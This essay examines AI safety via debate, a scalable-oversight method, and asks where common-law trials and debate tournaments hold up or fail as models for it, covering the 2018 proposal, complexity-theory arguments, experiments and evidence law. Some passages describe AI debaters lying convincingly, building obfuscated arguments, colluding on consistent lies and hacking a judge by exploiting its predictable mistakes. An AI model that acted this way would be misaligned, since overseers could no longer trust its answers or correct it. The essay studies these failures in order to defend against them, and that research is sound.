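# Where courts and competitive debate mislead as models for AI safety via debate

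## How trials, debate tournaments and AI debate work

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that their human overseers cannot settle alone. Two AI systems argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the system that won. Three OpenAI researchers, Irving, Christiano and Amodei, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Trials and debate tournaments are much older contests of roughly the same form. In a common-law trial, lawyers argue before jurors who know less about the case than the lawyers do. In a debate tournament, students argue for and against a set topic and someone votes. The rules of these contests differ from those of AI debate more than the resemblance suggests.

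AI debate is meant to help people judge answers they can't evaluate on their own. People can demonstrate some tasks for a system to copy. They can't perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. With harder tasks, a person may be unable to tell whether an answer is any good. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the person then has to judge whether the alleged flaw is real, so the first system needs a chance to reply, and the debate continues in this way.

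### The 2018 game

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

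The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Alaska then looks right until Bob says that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge's feeling of certainty is no reason to stop, because a judge could easily have felt certain after Bob's recommendation and again after Alice's reply.

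Neither debater lists everything relevant, such as the beaches or the February weather. They follow one line of argument, and a debater who abandons it loses. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule keeps debates short. The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it, chosen by two opponents who are each looking for weaknesses in the other's argument.

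AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a lying debater should expect to lose, and training a system to win also trains it to be honest. They treated it as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others. They also worried that training might not stabilize. Two debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies through lack of practice, and so make it possible for one of them to start lying again.

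### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and assumed they would play perfectly.

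By itself, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system proposes a solution and H only checks it, they can solve the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check, as a completed sudoku is. With an opponent, Alice wins only if she has an opening x that beats every possible reply y. For a question q, this is written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further exchange adds another "there is a move such that, for every reply". When the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers all of PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

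For example, suppose the question is how many primes lie below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half, and subtracting gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks the false part again, and after a hundred splits they disagree about one number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether that number is prime.

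The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that for the problems debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In one of their constructions, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, most of them to identify the gate Bob means.

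The weak point is that Bob must know the true counts to name the false half, and the proof assumes he has the computing power to find them. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) credit a 2020 analysis by Beth Barnes with identifying the problem this causes for realistic debaters. One side can produce an obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose faulty step neither debater can locate. Li, Xun and colleagues propose penalising fragile arguments. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it don't, so Bob has a good chance of catching her by checking a few at random. If she says 50 out of 99 do, one wrongly counted paper is enough to make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rules, Bob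 wins by showing that her argument is this fragile. This restores the guarantee, but only for questions that can be broken down into steps that are robust enough.

A second gap is that a winning strategy can exist without training finding it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who must learn what the judge accepts from one verdict at a time. It constructs problems that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes but opposed debaters cannot learn at all. In some of its problems, a learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. These are constructed worst cases, and practical training may go better. Still, the PSPACE result, which Irving and colleagues themselves called an analogy, is best read as an account of what the rules permit.

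### How researchers run AI debates

Irving and colleagues proposed training by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaZero did. Self-play keeps the two sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob is unable to refute. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) applied the same principle to different roles in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker AI judge, which did not change during training, voted eight times on each exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic offers no rival answer, as if Bob objected to Alaska without proposing Bali.

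Many experiments don't train the debaters. They test whether listening to a debate helps a judge, which requires debaters who are ahead of the judge in some way. In 2018 no AI system could out-argue a person in ordinary language, so Irving and colleagues suggested letting the debaters see facts that the judge cannot. This information gap substitutes a debater who knows more than the judge for one who thinks better. In their small experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit, and each claimed it was a different numeral. They took turns revealing single pixels to a judge program, and could not lie about a pixel. The judge identified 59.4% of digits when shown six random pixels. When an honest and a lying debater chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

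*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes later experiments that used text. Debaters had read a long story, and the judge saw only the excerpts they chose to quote. The experimenters told each debater which of two answers to defend, whereas in the 2018 game both debaters may defend the same answer and nobody has to argue for a falsehood.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that may be wrong, and the judge asks questions and then decides. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where a person assesses one system's persuasive output with no opponent to object. Bowman reported that, with human debaters and the hidden story, judges were about ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and the debate transcripts were about a third shorter.

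However, debates in which the judge lacks information may be a poor guide to debates in which the judge lacks ability. Quoting a missing page of the story helps a judge who can follow the argument, but not one who can't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) therefore hid nothing from the judges and used debaters that were more capable than they were. In the paper's review of earlier work, debate helped judges when the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

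### A common-law trial

Common-law systems, such as the American federal courts, descend from English law. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a guide from the federal judiciary, a civil case begins when a plaintiff files a complaint describing an injury and how the defendant caused it. In a criminal case, the government brings the charge. The parties' lawyers assemble the evidence. Before a civil trial, they may go through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, and they may question witnesses under oath.

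Lawyers make their case at trial mostly through witnesses. A witness swears to tell the truth and answers questions from the side that called them, and then the opposing lawyer cross-examines them. Lawyers also introduce documents, photographs and objects as exhibits. The trial judge decides what the jury may hear, and a lawyer can object to a question that is irrelevant, unfairly prejudicial or outside what the witness personally knows. According to U.S. Courts, opening statements in a criminal trial may only describe what the evidence will show, and lawyers must save their arguments until the testimony is over.

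The jury, or the trial judge if there is no jury, then decides what happened. The burden of proof determines who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. A civil plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, as U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* explains, and federal criminal juries must be unanimous. The 2018 game has no such rule, since the judge just names the better debater. Bowman's version comes closer because the judge can stay at 50–50 if neither side is fully convincing.

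The loser can normally appeal, though the government cannot appeal an acquittal. According to U.S. Courts, the appeal court works from the existing record, hears no witnesses, and expects the appellant to show a legal error that affected the decision. More than 90% of federal criminal defendants plead guilty, so few go to trial.

Much of continental Europe has traditionally used an inquisitorial system instead, in which a judge or other official directs the investigation and does much of the questioning. The lawyers test and add to that inquiry rather than presenting two rival cases, as common-law lawyers do.

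### A tournament round

A debate round starts from a motion, the statement in dispute, which American school debaters usually call a resolution. One side supports it and the other opposes it. Debaters' beliefs don't affect which side they get. In most events run by the National Speech & Debate Association, the largest American body for school debating, the organisers assign sides before the round. In the Public Forum event, the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a speaking position. Over a tournament, debaters should expect to argue both sides.

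Policy debate, a two-against-two event, has strict time limits. The National Speech & Debate Association's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) allots four opening speeches of eight minutes each, a three-minute cross-examination after each, and four rebuttals of five minutes each, for a total of 64 minutes. Each team also gets eight minutes of preparation time. There are no witnesses, so the debaters question each other, and they must produce their sources if an opponent asks.

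The tournament judge listens in silence and takes notes. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Judging Debate*, the judge must keep personal views on the topic out of the decision, and then fills in a ballot with the winner, points for each speaker and written reasons. The ballot records who argued better in that debate, not whether the motion is true, and another team may well win with the opposite case an hour later.

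### Four questions for any comparison

A comparison between these institutions and AI debate can go wrong in several places, so it helps to ask, in order, what the institution does, which mechanism makes it work, whether AI debate has that mechanism or a substitute, and whether the difference helps or hurts.

Federal courts keep witnesses out of the room until they testify, so that they cannot adjust their stories to what others have said. In AI debate, each debater normally reads what the other has said. Step two partly makes up for this by having debaters commit to an answer before the argument starts. Irving and colleagues also ran their digit game without this commitment, so that the liar could settle on a false numeral as the pixels came out. The honest debater's win rate fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels, and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. Committing first therefore helps a good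 deal, at least in a toy game where nobody can fake the evidence. But it commits debaters only to the main answer. A debater arguing in prose can still rework every supporting claim after reading the opponent's, much as a witness could after hearing everyone else's testimony.

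## How AI debate proposals have cited courts and tournaments

AI debate grew out of amplification and the Go program AlphaGo, not the courtroom, by Geoffrey Irving's account in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Amplification is a method in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for an AI system to answer. Irving had been imagining a system that explains its answers, another that explains the explanations, and so on, which he found ridiculously complicated. After AlphaGo, he saw that if each system looked for flaws in what the last one said, the scheme became a two-player game, and machine learning was already good at those. He compared AI debate with Go several times in the interview and never discussed courts or law.

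Since 2018, researchers have cited courts and tournaments as evidence that debate finds the truth, as a source of design ideas, as a warning, and as a substitute for experiments that nobody could run yet. These uses need different amounts of support. A rule is worth borrowing if it looks worth testing, but using courts as evidence requires showing that they usually get the facts right, and that they do so because of something AI debate also has.

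### The 2018 analogy

Irving and colleagues discussed human institutions in only a few paragraphs of the original proposal. They began, under the heading "No one is forced to lie", by contrasting their game, in which debaters choose what to defend, with legal argument and competitive debate. They left the choice open for two reasons. Rules that reward one player for fooling the judge require someone to define in advance what counts as fooling, which nobody can do on hard questions. Such rules would also explicitly train a system to deceive. They hoped that, given the choice, both debaters would end up telling the truth as convincingly as they could. The judge could encourage this by punishing debaters whose opponents had exposed their misleading statements.

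Irving and colleagues were uneasy about training a superhuman system to be convincing. They considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but nobody had a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so the two systems could collude on a consistent set of lies. They therefore kept the contest, as in a trial, but did not require debaters to argue a particular side.

Irving and colleagues also called adversarial debates between humans "a useful analogy", because experts in litigation explain technical matters to trial judges and jurors who know nothing about the field, and AI debate has to bridge the same kind of gap. They said that a better understanding of when legal arguments lead to the truth, and when they fail to, would help people design AI debates, but they did not say that jurors usually cope with the gap.

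In the 2018 paper "AI safety via debate", courts are closest to a stand-in for experiments, since AI systems could not yet argue in ordinary language and courts had been running something similar for centuries. But the paper doesn't look at what courts had found, and its only source on either courts or competitive debate is an episode of the radio programme Radiolab about competitive debating.

### People in place of AI systems

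A year later, Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested a more direct stand-in for AI debate, in which people would play the debaters, a layperson would judge, and the experimenters would see whether the honest debater won.

Law has a small part in Irving and Askell's plan, as one of several neighbouring fields that might contribute and a source of experts who could serve as debaters. They also mention law when discussing who can lie well. If the dishonest debater is clumsy, the honest one wins easily and the experiment shows very little. Most experts only have practice at telling the truth, but Irving and Askell thought that people in law, politics and philosophy might be exceptions, since they may have training in constructing "intentionally misleading but self consistent narratives". They did not claim that courts find the truth, and they were interested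 in lawyers partly for a skill that makes other people distrust trials.

Their requirements for a good experiment also explain why court records are poor substitutes for experiments. The experimenters must know the right answer independently of the debate to tell whether the judge was right, but after a trial, the verdict is often the best answer anyone has. The experiment should also remove "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to make up a story, because an AI system may not have any.

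Irving and Askell describe a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. The judge can ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details as possible, because the honest player only has to describe the picture, while the liar has to invent one quickly. An AI system might invent details as quickly as it describes them. Jurors see witnesses in person, so if they do catch liars, they may rely partly on signals that a typed exchange between two AI systems would lack.

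Researchers have also recruited competitive debaters for experiments. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) wanted the strongest debaters they could get to argue about stories hidden from the judge, so they hired twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Another participant had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. Using such people as debaters assumes only that practice in debating makes someone better at arguing for an answer, whether it is right or wrong, and not that tournament verdicts can be trusted.

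### Borrowing formats and rules of evidence

Several researchers have borrowed the format of a trial or tournament. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two AI systems read the same detective story and accuse different suspects. The order of speeches draws on Public Forum and Lincoln-Douglas, two American school debating events. Each side gives one speech to reconstruct the scene, one to present its arguments and one to rebut. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report work from late 2019 that included a form of cross-examination. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of ways to have AI systems grade each other's output, describes a method in which a grader acts as judge, a critic as prosecutor and a defender as defence attorney.

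Researchers can borrow a format in this way without taking a view on how well courts work. The same survey describes ChatEval, a method modelled on human panel discussions. Its ratings agreed with human ratings more closely than a single AI judge's did, an improvement of roughly 10–16%. Researchers need tests like this one to tell whether a format helps, wherever it came from.

Cullen O'Keefe made a more ambitious proposal in *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, drawing on the rules for what a fact-finder may hear. He chose evidence law because it governs high-stakes arguments, such as those over criminal penalties or millions of dollars in damages. Parliamentary and election debates can also be high-stakes, but he thought they limited speakers less and aimed more at political theatre than at truth.

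American federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Evidence, and O'Keefe's argument relies on how a few of them work together. Their purpose, under Rule 102, is "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination". Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Rule 402 makes relevant evidence admissible unless another rule or law excludes it.

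Most of evidence law consists of rules for excluding evidence. Under Rule 403, a trial judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. Rule 404 limits the use of a person's character to show how they behaved on a particular occasion. For example, a prosecutor generally can't argue that a defendant must have started a fight because he is violent. His temper may well be relevant, but jurors could give it too much weight. Other rules restrict second-hand statements and attacks on a witness's credibility based on past convictions or religious beliefs.

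O'Keefe thought researchers could treat these exceptions as a list of arguments to watch for, since courts have long experience of what misleads people. Developers could also train debaters not to use such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge saw the debate.

The mediator would do part of a trial judge's job, but it is not obvious who could fill the role. A trial judge can usually understand the evidence well enough to see why it might mislead a jury. In an AI debate about something beyond human expertise, a human mediator might miss a misleading argument for the same reasons the debate's judge would. An AI mediator might catch it, but the developers would have to trust it to screen fairly, and they turned to debate because they lacked a system they could trust. Rules that need no judgement to apply, such as a ban on mentioning the opponent's past debates, avoid this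 problem, but Rule 403 requires someone to weigh the value of the evidence against the harm it might do.

One commenter on the proposal called it "eminently sensible" but pointed out that rules developed for deciding guilt or innocence may not suit other questions. Another questioned whether the rules had evolved towards truth, since they might have evolved to serve the legal system's other purposes. The people who changed them could also have been wrong about which kinds of evidence lead to bad decisions.

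O'Keefe replied that truth is the stated goal of the rules of evidence and that most of their content fits it. The low bar for relevance fits the aim of using all the available information, and most of the exceptions make sense as corrections for the ways people misjudge evidence. He agreed that the legal system has other goals, but said that it mostly pursues them outside evidence law. Time limits on bringing a case serve finality, for example, and the demand for proof beyond reasonable doubt reflects a preference for punishing too little over punishing too much. He also named some evidence rules that serve other goals. The privilege that keeps conversations between lawyers and clients out of court protects the relationship but makes the truth harder to establish, and courts interpret such privileges narrowly for that reason.

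This answers the question about purpose well, but it mostly doesn't address the worry about mistakes, since a rule meant to help find the truth can fail to do so. O'Keefe offered no test of whether jurors who never hear about a defendant's character reach more accurate verdicts than jurors who do. AI debate has an advantage over courts here, because researchers can run the same debate a thousand times with a rule and a thousand times without it, on questions whose answers they know. They would probably have to run such tests anyway, because the Federal Rules developed around the weaknesses of human jurors facing human lawyers, and an AI judge may have different weaknesses.

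### Litigation as evidence and as a warning

Researchers have rarely used courts as evidence that debate works. *Law Informs Code* (2022), which proposes a legal approach to aligning AI systems with people, calls adversarial debate "fundamental to legal processes" and then turns directly to research on AI debate. The passage establishes only that lawyers argue against each other, not how often the right side wins.

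Michael and colleagues discuss the comparison at more length, noting that people in common-law countries commonly regard adversarial litigation as a way of seeking the truth. The usual rationale is that if each side has a committed advocate, someone has a reason to find and present the best evidence for each answer, while an investigation that neglects one side may miss something important. They connect this with their own experiment, in which about half of the judges' mistakes in consultancy involved a dishonest expert who hid key evidence from the judge. Their evidence for the rationale is this experiment, and they give no measurement of how often courts are right.

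Michael and colleagues discuss litigation mostly as a warning, and take five criticisms of it from the American federal judges Jerome Frank and Marvin Frankel and the law professor Keith Findley.

1. Frankel objected that the outcome depends partly on which advocate is more skilful and has the better stock of tricks.
2. Findley pointed out that American prosecutors usually have more money than the defence, as well as access to the crime scene and the cooperation of police and forensic laboratories.
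3. Findley also criticised "trial by ambush", in which lawyers keep evidence secret so that their opponents will be unprepared for it.
4. Frankel complained that full trials are so slow and expensive that many cases end in plea bargains instead, sometimes against the client's interests.
5. Frank argued that advocates distort the facts by presenting hostile versions of them, for example through the way they handle witnesses.

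The reply to complaints about unequal skill and resources is that two copies of the same AI model can argue opposite sides. This is an advantage over courts, which cannot give the prosecution and the defence the same lawyer with the same memory, budget and files.

When two lawyers are equally good, the result depends on which side is easier to argue. AI debate between equally capable models therefore still depends on the central claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. An honest debater can lose to an equally capable liar who uses an obfuscated argument. Two copies of a model also share their blind spots, whereas a different lawyer might notice what the first one missed.

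Ambush should also be less of a problem, at least when both debaters have the same documents and enough time to respond. But in a quarter of the debates that Michael and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

In reply to the complaint about cost, Michael and colleagues say that long debates are much more feasible for AI systems than for people in a courtroom. That is true of the arguing, but someone still has to judge. They deducted points from their own judges' scores for every extra round because a human supervisor's time is limited. Irving and colleagues had suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, which would save time but replace the human judge with an AI. The complaint about plea bargains has no close counterpart in AI debate, since a debater has no client who could go to prison.

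Findley and other critics of adversarial trials can point to the inquisitorial system, with its neutral magistrate, as an alternative. Michael and colleagues argue that AI developers can't just switch to it. An AI system could serve as a neutral magistrate only if its training had rewarded it for seeking the truth, and nobody knows how to reward that on questions where people can't check the answers. Debate is an attempt to solve that problem, so relying on an honest AI investigator instead would assume the problem was already solved.

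The argument is convincing within its scope, and it limits what legal research could show. If someone proved that magistrates find the truth more often than opposing lawyers do, courts would have a reason to change, but AI developers would still lack trustworthy magistrates. However, the argument only rules out giving the job to an AI system. A human judge can do some of a magistrate's work by asking questions and directing the debate, as Michael and colleagues' judges did. Irving and Askell had seen why this might help. In an informal debate about computer science, a layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest debater never learned of the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

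Michael and colleagues do not answer Frank's objection to hostile versions of the facts. They call it an open question whether, and when, weighing such versions leads to the truth. They add that critics of the legal system have faulted the judging as well as the advocacy. By their account, Frank argued in 1930 that judging is partly motivated reasoning, in which people look for grounds for a conclusion they already favour.

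Three years later, Carro and colleagues opened their paper with a maxim from trial advocacy: "The case is won or lost in jury selection." Lawyers on both sides of an American jury trial usually have a say in who sits on the jury, so the maxim is advice on how to win. It also implies that the arguments don't decide the case. In AI debate, researchers choose the judges, but a debater may still learn its judge's weaknesses and engage in judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's predictable mistakes instead of by being right.

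Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, also from 2026, which suggests another remedy borrowed from courts, a jury whose members don't all make the same mistakes. They tested diverse and non-diverse panels of three to seven judges, who either discussed the case or voted separately. They treat the jury as both a warning and a design idea, without relying on its reputation for either.

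### Why later experiments look more like trials

Irving and colleagues dropped their rule that debaters choose their own sides in their first experiment, a digit game between one honest program and one liar. For the version with people and photographs, they recommended assigning sides at random, because two people might both prefer to tell the truth. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a similar test with two experts who agree on the answer to a question. A coin flip decides which of them can win only by lying. If the honest player can beat any liar, a system that learns to play well should choose to be honest.

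Most later researchers have also assigned debaters their answers. Michael and colleagues list this as a departure from the 2018 proposal and explain that it guarantees one debater on the right side and one on the wrong side. In the detective stories, one system accuses the culprit and the other accuses someone innocent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a partial exception from 2024, an "open debate" in which one debater chooses its position and the other has to oppose it.

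Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted a broader true or false view of the topic. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and developers train such models to be truthful. The researchers were concerned that the two copies would drift towards the same position and express it in different words. That would have spoiled the experiment's measurement, although two debaters converging on the truth would have been a success in the 2018 game.

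Assigning sides makes the judge's task harder because one debater always defends a false answer, but easier because the other always defends the right one. Debaters with a free choice could both pick the same wrong answer, leaving nobody to argue for the truth. Courts don't guarantee a truthful side either, since a plaintiff and a defendant can both give false accounts. An experiment with assigned sides therefore tests whether a judge can recognise the truth when someone argues for it, but not whether debaters who are free to choose would argue for it, as Irving and colleagues hoped training would lead them to do.

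## Suppressed evidence and final acquittals: whether trials aim at truth

A trial can end in a factually wrong verdict without anyone having made a mistake. American courts throw out sound evidence if the police broke the law to get it. They let clients keep secret what they told their lawyers, and they leave an acquittal standing even if the defendant later confesses. The people who run the courts know that these rules make verdicts somewhat less accurate, but keep them for other reasons. How well courts test adversarial argument therefore depends partly on how hard they try to find the truth.

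### Rules that give up accuracy

In 1957, police in Cleveland forced their way into Dollree Mapp's home while looking for a suspect in a bombing. They found books and pictures that Ohio law treated as obscene, and a jury convicted her of possessing them. Nobody produced a search warrant at her trial. In Mapp v. Ohio (1961), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that state courts, like federal ones, must exclude evidence from unconstitutional searches.

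Most of the exclusions O'Keefe discussed keep jurors from hearing things they might misjudge, but jurors would have understood Mapp's books. The rule that excluded them exists mainly to discourage illegal searches by taking away what the police gain from them. Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, quoted a fellow judge, Walter Schaefer, complaining that criminal courts were now "trying the conduct of the police" in cases where nobody doubted the defendant's guilt. Schaefer accepted this when it protected other important values, but thought many of the grounds for derailing a case had little or no moral justification.

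A court has this problem because a single verdict both answers the question of guilt and decides whether the prosecution wins. AI developers can separate the answer from the reward. Suppose a debater breaks into a private account and finds a document that settles the question. The developers could use the document to get the right answer and still refuse to reward the debater that stole it.

Lawyer-client privilege can require a lawyer to keep quiet about facts the jury needs to hear. Frankel asked whether it would really be too much to ask that a client be "stuck with the truth", though he admitted that the implications might be unacceptable. He also described plea talks, which normally start from the understanding that the defendant is guilty. When they fail, usually over the sentence, the defendant goes to trial, the jury generally can't hear about the offer to plead guilty, and the defence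 lawyer tries to win an acquittal. In AI debate there is no client to protect, so developers can read whatever a debater wrote while preparing its case, though those notes may not reveal how the debater reached its answer.

The bar on retrying an acquitted defendant can leave even an obviously wrong verdict in place. In 1955, a Mississippi jury acquitted Roy Bryant and J. W. Milam of murdering Emmett Till, a fourteen-year-old Black boy. A few months later, the two men told Look magazine how they had killed him, but Mississippi could not try them for the murder again.

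The bar on retrials does prevent some errors, though. If a prosecutor could retry an innocent defendant after each acquittal, and each trial carried an independent 5% chance of conviction, the chance of a conviction within five trials would be about 23%. Researchers can run a debate twenty times and count all twenty results instead of stopping at the first verdict they like. This reduces random error, but not a systematic error that the judge makes every time.

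### Cases that end without a verdict

Plea bargains and settlements are a larger departure from truth-seeking than any rule of evidence because they are so common. Few federal criminal defendants go to trial, and most civil cases also end without one.

A plea bargain depends on the odds of conviction, which may have little to do with guilt. Suppose a defendant expects a ten-year sentence if convicted and thinks the chance of conviction is 30%. The expected sentence is then three years, so an offer of two years may look attractive whether or not the defendant is guilty. Frankel contrasted American practice with continental Europe, where plea bargaining then seemed not to exist. Germany, Italy and France have since introduced forms of it.

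Civil settlements can also leave the facts undecided, as happened in the litigation over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans claimed that dioxin, a toxic contaminant in it, had given them cancer and other illnesses. As Nesson (1986) recounts in *Agent Orange Meets the Blue Bus*, thousands joined a class action, and the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, approved a $180 million settlement. About three hundred plaintiffs had refused to join, and Weinstein dismissed their claims before trial because, in his view, the studies clearly failed to show that Agent Orange had caused their illnesses. He thought the class would have lost for the same reason if it had not settled.

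One group received $180 million and the other received nothing, and no jury decided whether dioxin had made anyone ill. Nesson, a law professor, thought Weinstein was wrong about what counts as proof, but still called the overall result a tremendous accomplishment because it promised compensation to a mass of plaintiffs and gave at least some sense of justice. That is a reasonable way to assess a settlement, but it would make no sense for an AI debate about whether dioxin causes cancer, where a compromise between the two sides' answers would be a number that neither side had grounds to believe.

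Settlement also makes trial verdicts a poor sample of the disputes that courts handle, even if the verdict data were perfect. The cases that reach trial are often those in which the two sides disagreed about the odds of winning or couldn't agree on a price.

### The burden of proof

The burden of proof lowers the accuracy of verdicts, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a ratio that many lawyers associate with the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. If a defendant is guilty with probability p, the expected harm is p from acquitting and 10(1 − p) from convicting. Convicting is therefore better only when p > 10(1 − p), which means p > 10/11, or about 91%.

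Suppose 200 defendants are each 80% likely to be guilty. That is below the threshold, so the court acquits all 200, and about 160 of the acquittals are factually wrong. Convicting everyone would have produced only about 40 wrong verdicts, but at ten points each, those errors would have totaled 400 points, compared with 160 for the false acquittals. The rule worked as intended, even though only about 20% of the verdicts were right, a lower rate than tossing a coin would give.

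Real defendants don't arrive in groups with known probabilities, and people disagree about how often real courts make this trade. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued that proof beyond a reasonable doubt leads to a large number of false acquittals, a claim that *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* disputes. Laudan's main objection was that the standard turns a question about the strength of the evidence into one about how confident jurors feel, and so is not a genuine standard of proof.

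Courts don't simply apply a probability threshold either. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, discusses a hypothetical case of Nesson's in which twenty-five prisoners are in a yard and twenty-four of them murder a guard while the other hides in a shed. If nobody can tell which prisoner hid, each is 96% likely to be guilty. The ten-to-one rule favors convicting all twenty-five, because the one false conviction counts as 10 points of harm, while acquitting them all would count as 24. Many people would still hesitate to let a jury convict any of them on that evidence. Shaviro describes a similar reluctance in civil law, where one rule denies compensation even when the defendant is 80% likely to be responsible.

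Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that even if mathematical methods made trials significantly more accurate, courts should not generally use them because they would conflict too much with other important values.

An AI debate can avoid most of this. The judge can simply report a probability, such as 80%, as some experiments already allow, and the people who use the answer can apply their own threshold. A company might require 91% confidence that a program is safe before releasing it. Caution then affects the decision but not the estimate. This matters even more if the verdict also trains the debaters, because a judge who deliberately favors one side would reward false answers on that side.

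### What a trial is for

In a chapter of *Courts on Trial* (1949), Jerome Frank set out two views of the purpose of trials. *The value of truth* (Bankowski, 1981) describes the chapter as a "slashing attack" on adversarial methods. On the "truth" theory, a court should get as close as it can to what actually happened. On the "fight" theory, a lawsuit is a civilised replacement for a brawl, and the court's job is to see that both sides fight by the rules. Lawyers tend to reply that these come to the same thing because a hard fight brings out the facts. Frank agreed that partisans sometimes find evidence that a neutral investigator would miss, but he thought they also hid and distorted a great deal of evidence.

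Frankel took up the argument a quarter of a century later, after nine years as a trial judge. He thought the American system "rates truth too low" among the values courts should serve. An advocate's job, he argued, is to win without breaking the law, and on any given day a considerable share of the lawyers in court can win only if the court fails to find the truth. He believed that most defendants who go to trial are guilty, and that juries acquit far more guilty people than they convict innocent ones. He acknowledged that he had not quantified these claims and had based them on observation, reading and conversations with other judges. His lecture is therefore useful evidence of what lawyers try to do, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

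His point about incompatible aims applies better to AI debate experiments with assigned sides than to the original 2018 proposal. When the question has one right answer, the debater assigned the wrong one cannot pursue both truth and victory. In the 2018 game, debaters choose their own answers, so both can argue for what is true and still try to win.

Frankel wanted to keep the adversary system but modify it, and suggested that lawyers should have a duty to pursue the truth even when this somewhat harms their clients. *The Ethics of the Adversary System*, which treats truth and justice as separate goals, argues that ethical rules of this kind would make litigation less accurate. If so, even someone who cared only about truth might want lawyers to stay partisan.

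The legal philosopher Lon Fuller also defended partisanship as an aid to truth. In a 1958 report on lawyers' professional responsibilities, he and John Randall argued that people who investigate a case alone tend to settle too early on a familiar explanation, and that two advocates keep the question open longer. Irving and colleagues' holiday example relied on the same assumption. The assumption is about how people think, so researchers can test it without knowing how accurate courts are.

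*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) defends courts on different grounds. It argues that a court is defined by guaranteeing the people a decision affects a chance to present evidence and reasoned arguments. The judge must listen to those arguments, whereas a voter is free to ignore a political broadcast. Because the parties can take part only by giving reasons, the decision must be open to rational defence. This is a good reason to hold a hearing even if it sometimes leads to the wrong result. It doesn't support AI debate, because the people affected by the answer usually aren't the ones arguing, and the debaters are there only to help the judge.

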